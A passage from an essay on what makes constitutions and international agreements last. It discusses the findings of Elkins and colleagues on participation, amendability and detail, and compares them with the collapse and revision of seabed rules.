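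Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions last longer when more groups take part in writing them, when amendment is easier, and when the text is more detailed. The first two findings fit the seabed rules, which collapsed because essential countries rejected them and then recovered through a revision. The third seems not to, since the detailed rules were the ones that failed. Detail may help when it settles who decides and how, but do harm when it writes a forecast into law. The correlations might also arise because peaceful countries are better at writing inclusive constitutions and would have kept almost any they wrote.

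A particular right may also last much longer than 19 years, because new constitutions often repeat the rights in the old ones. Other rights remain in the text for decades while governments ignore them. For someone whose income depends on an entitlement, the useful measure would be how many years the payments continued, but nobody has collected that data for a comparable range of agreements.
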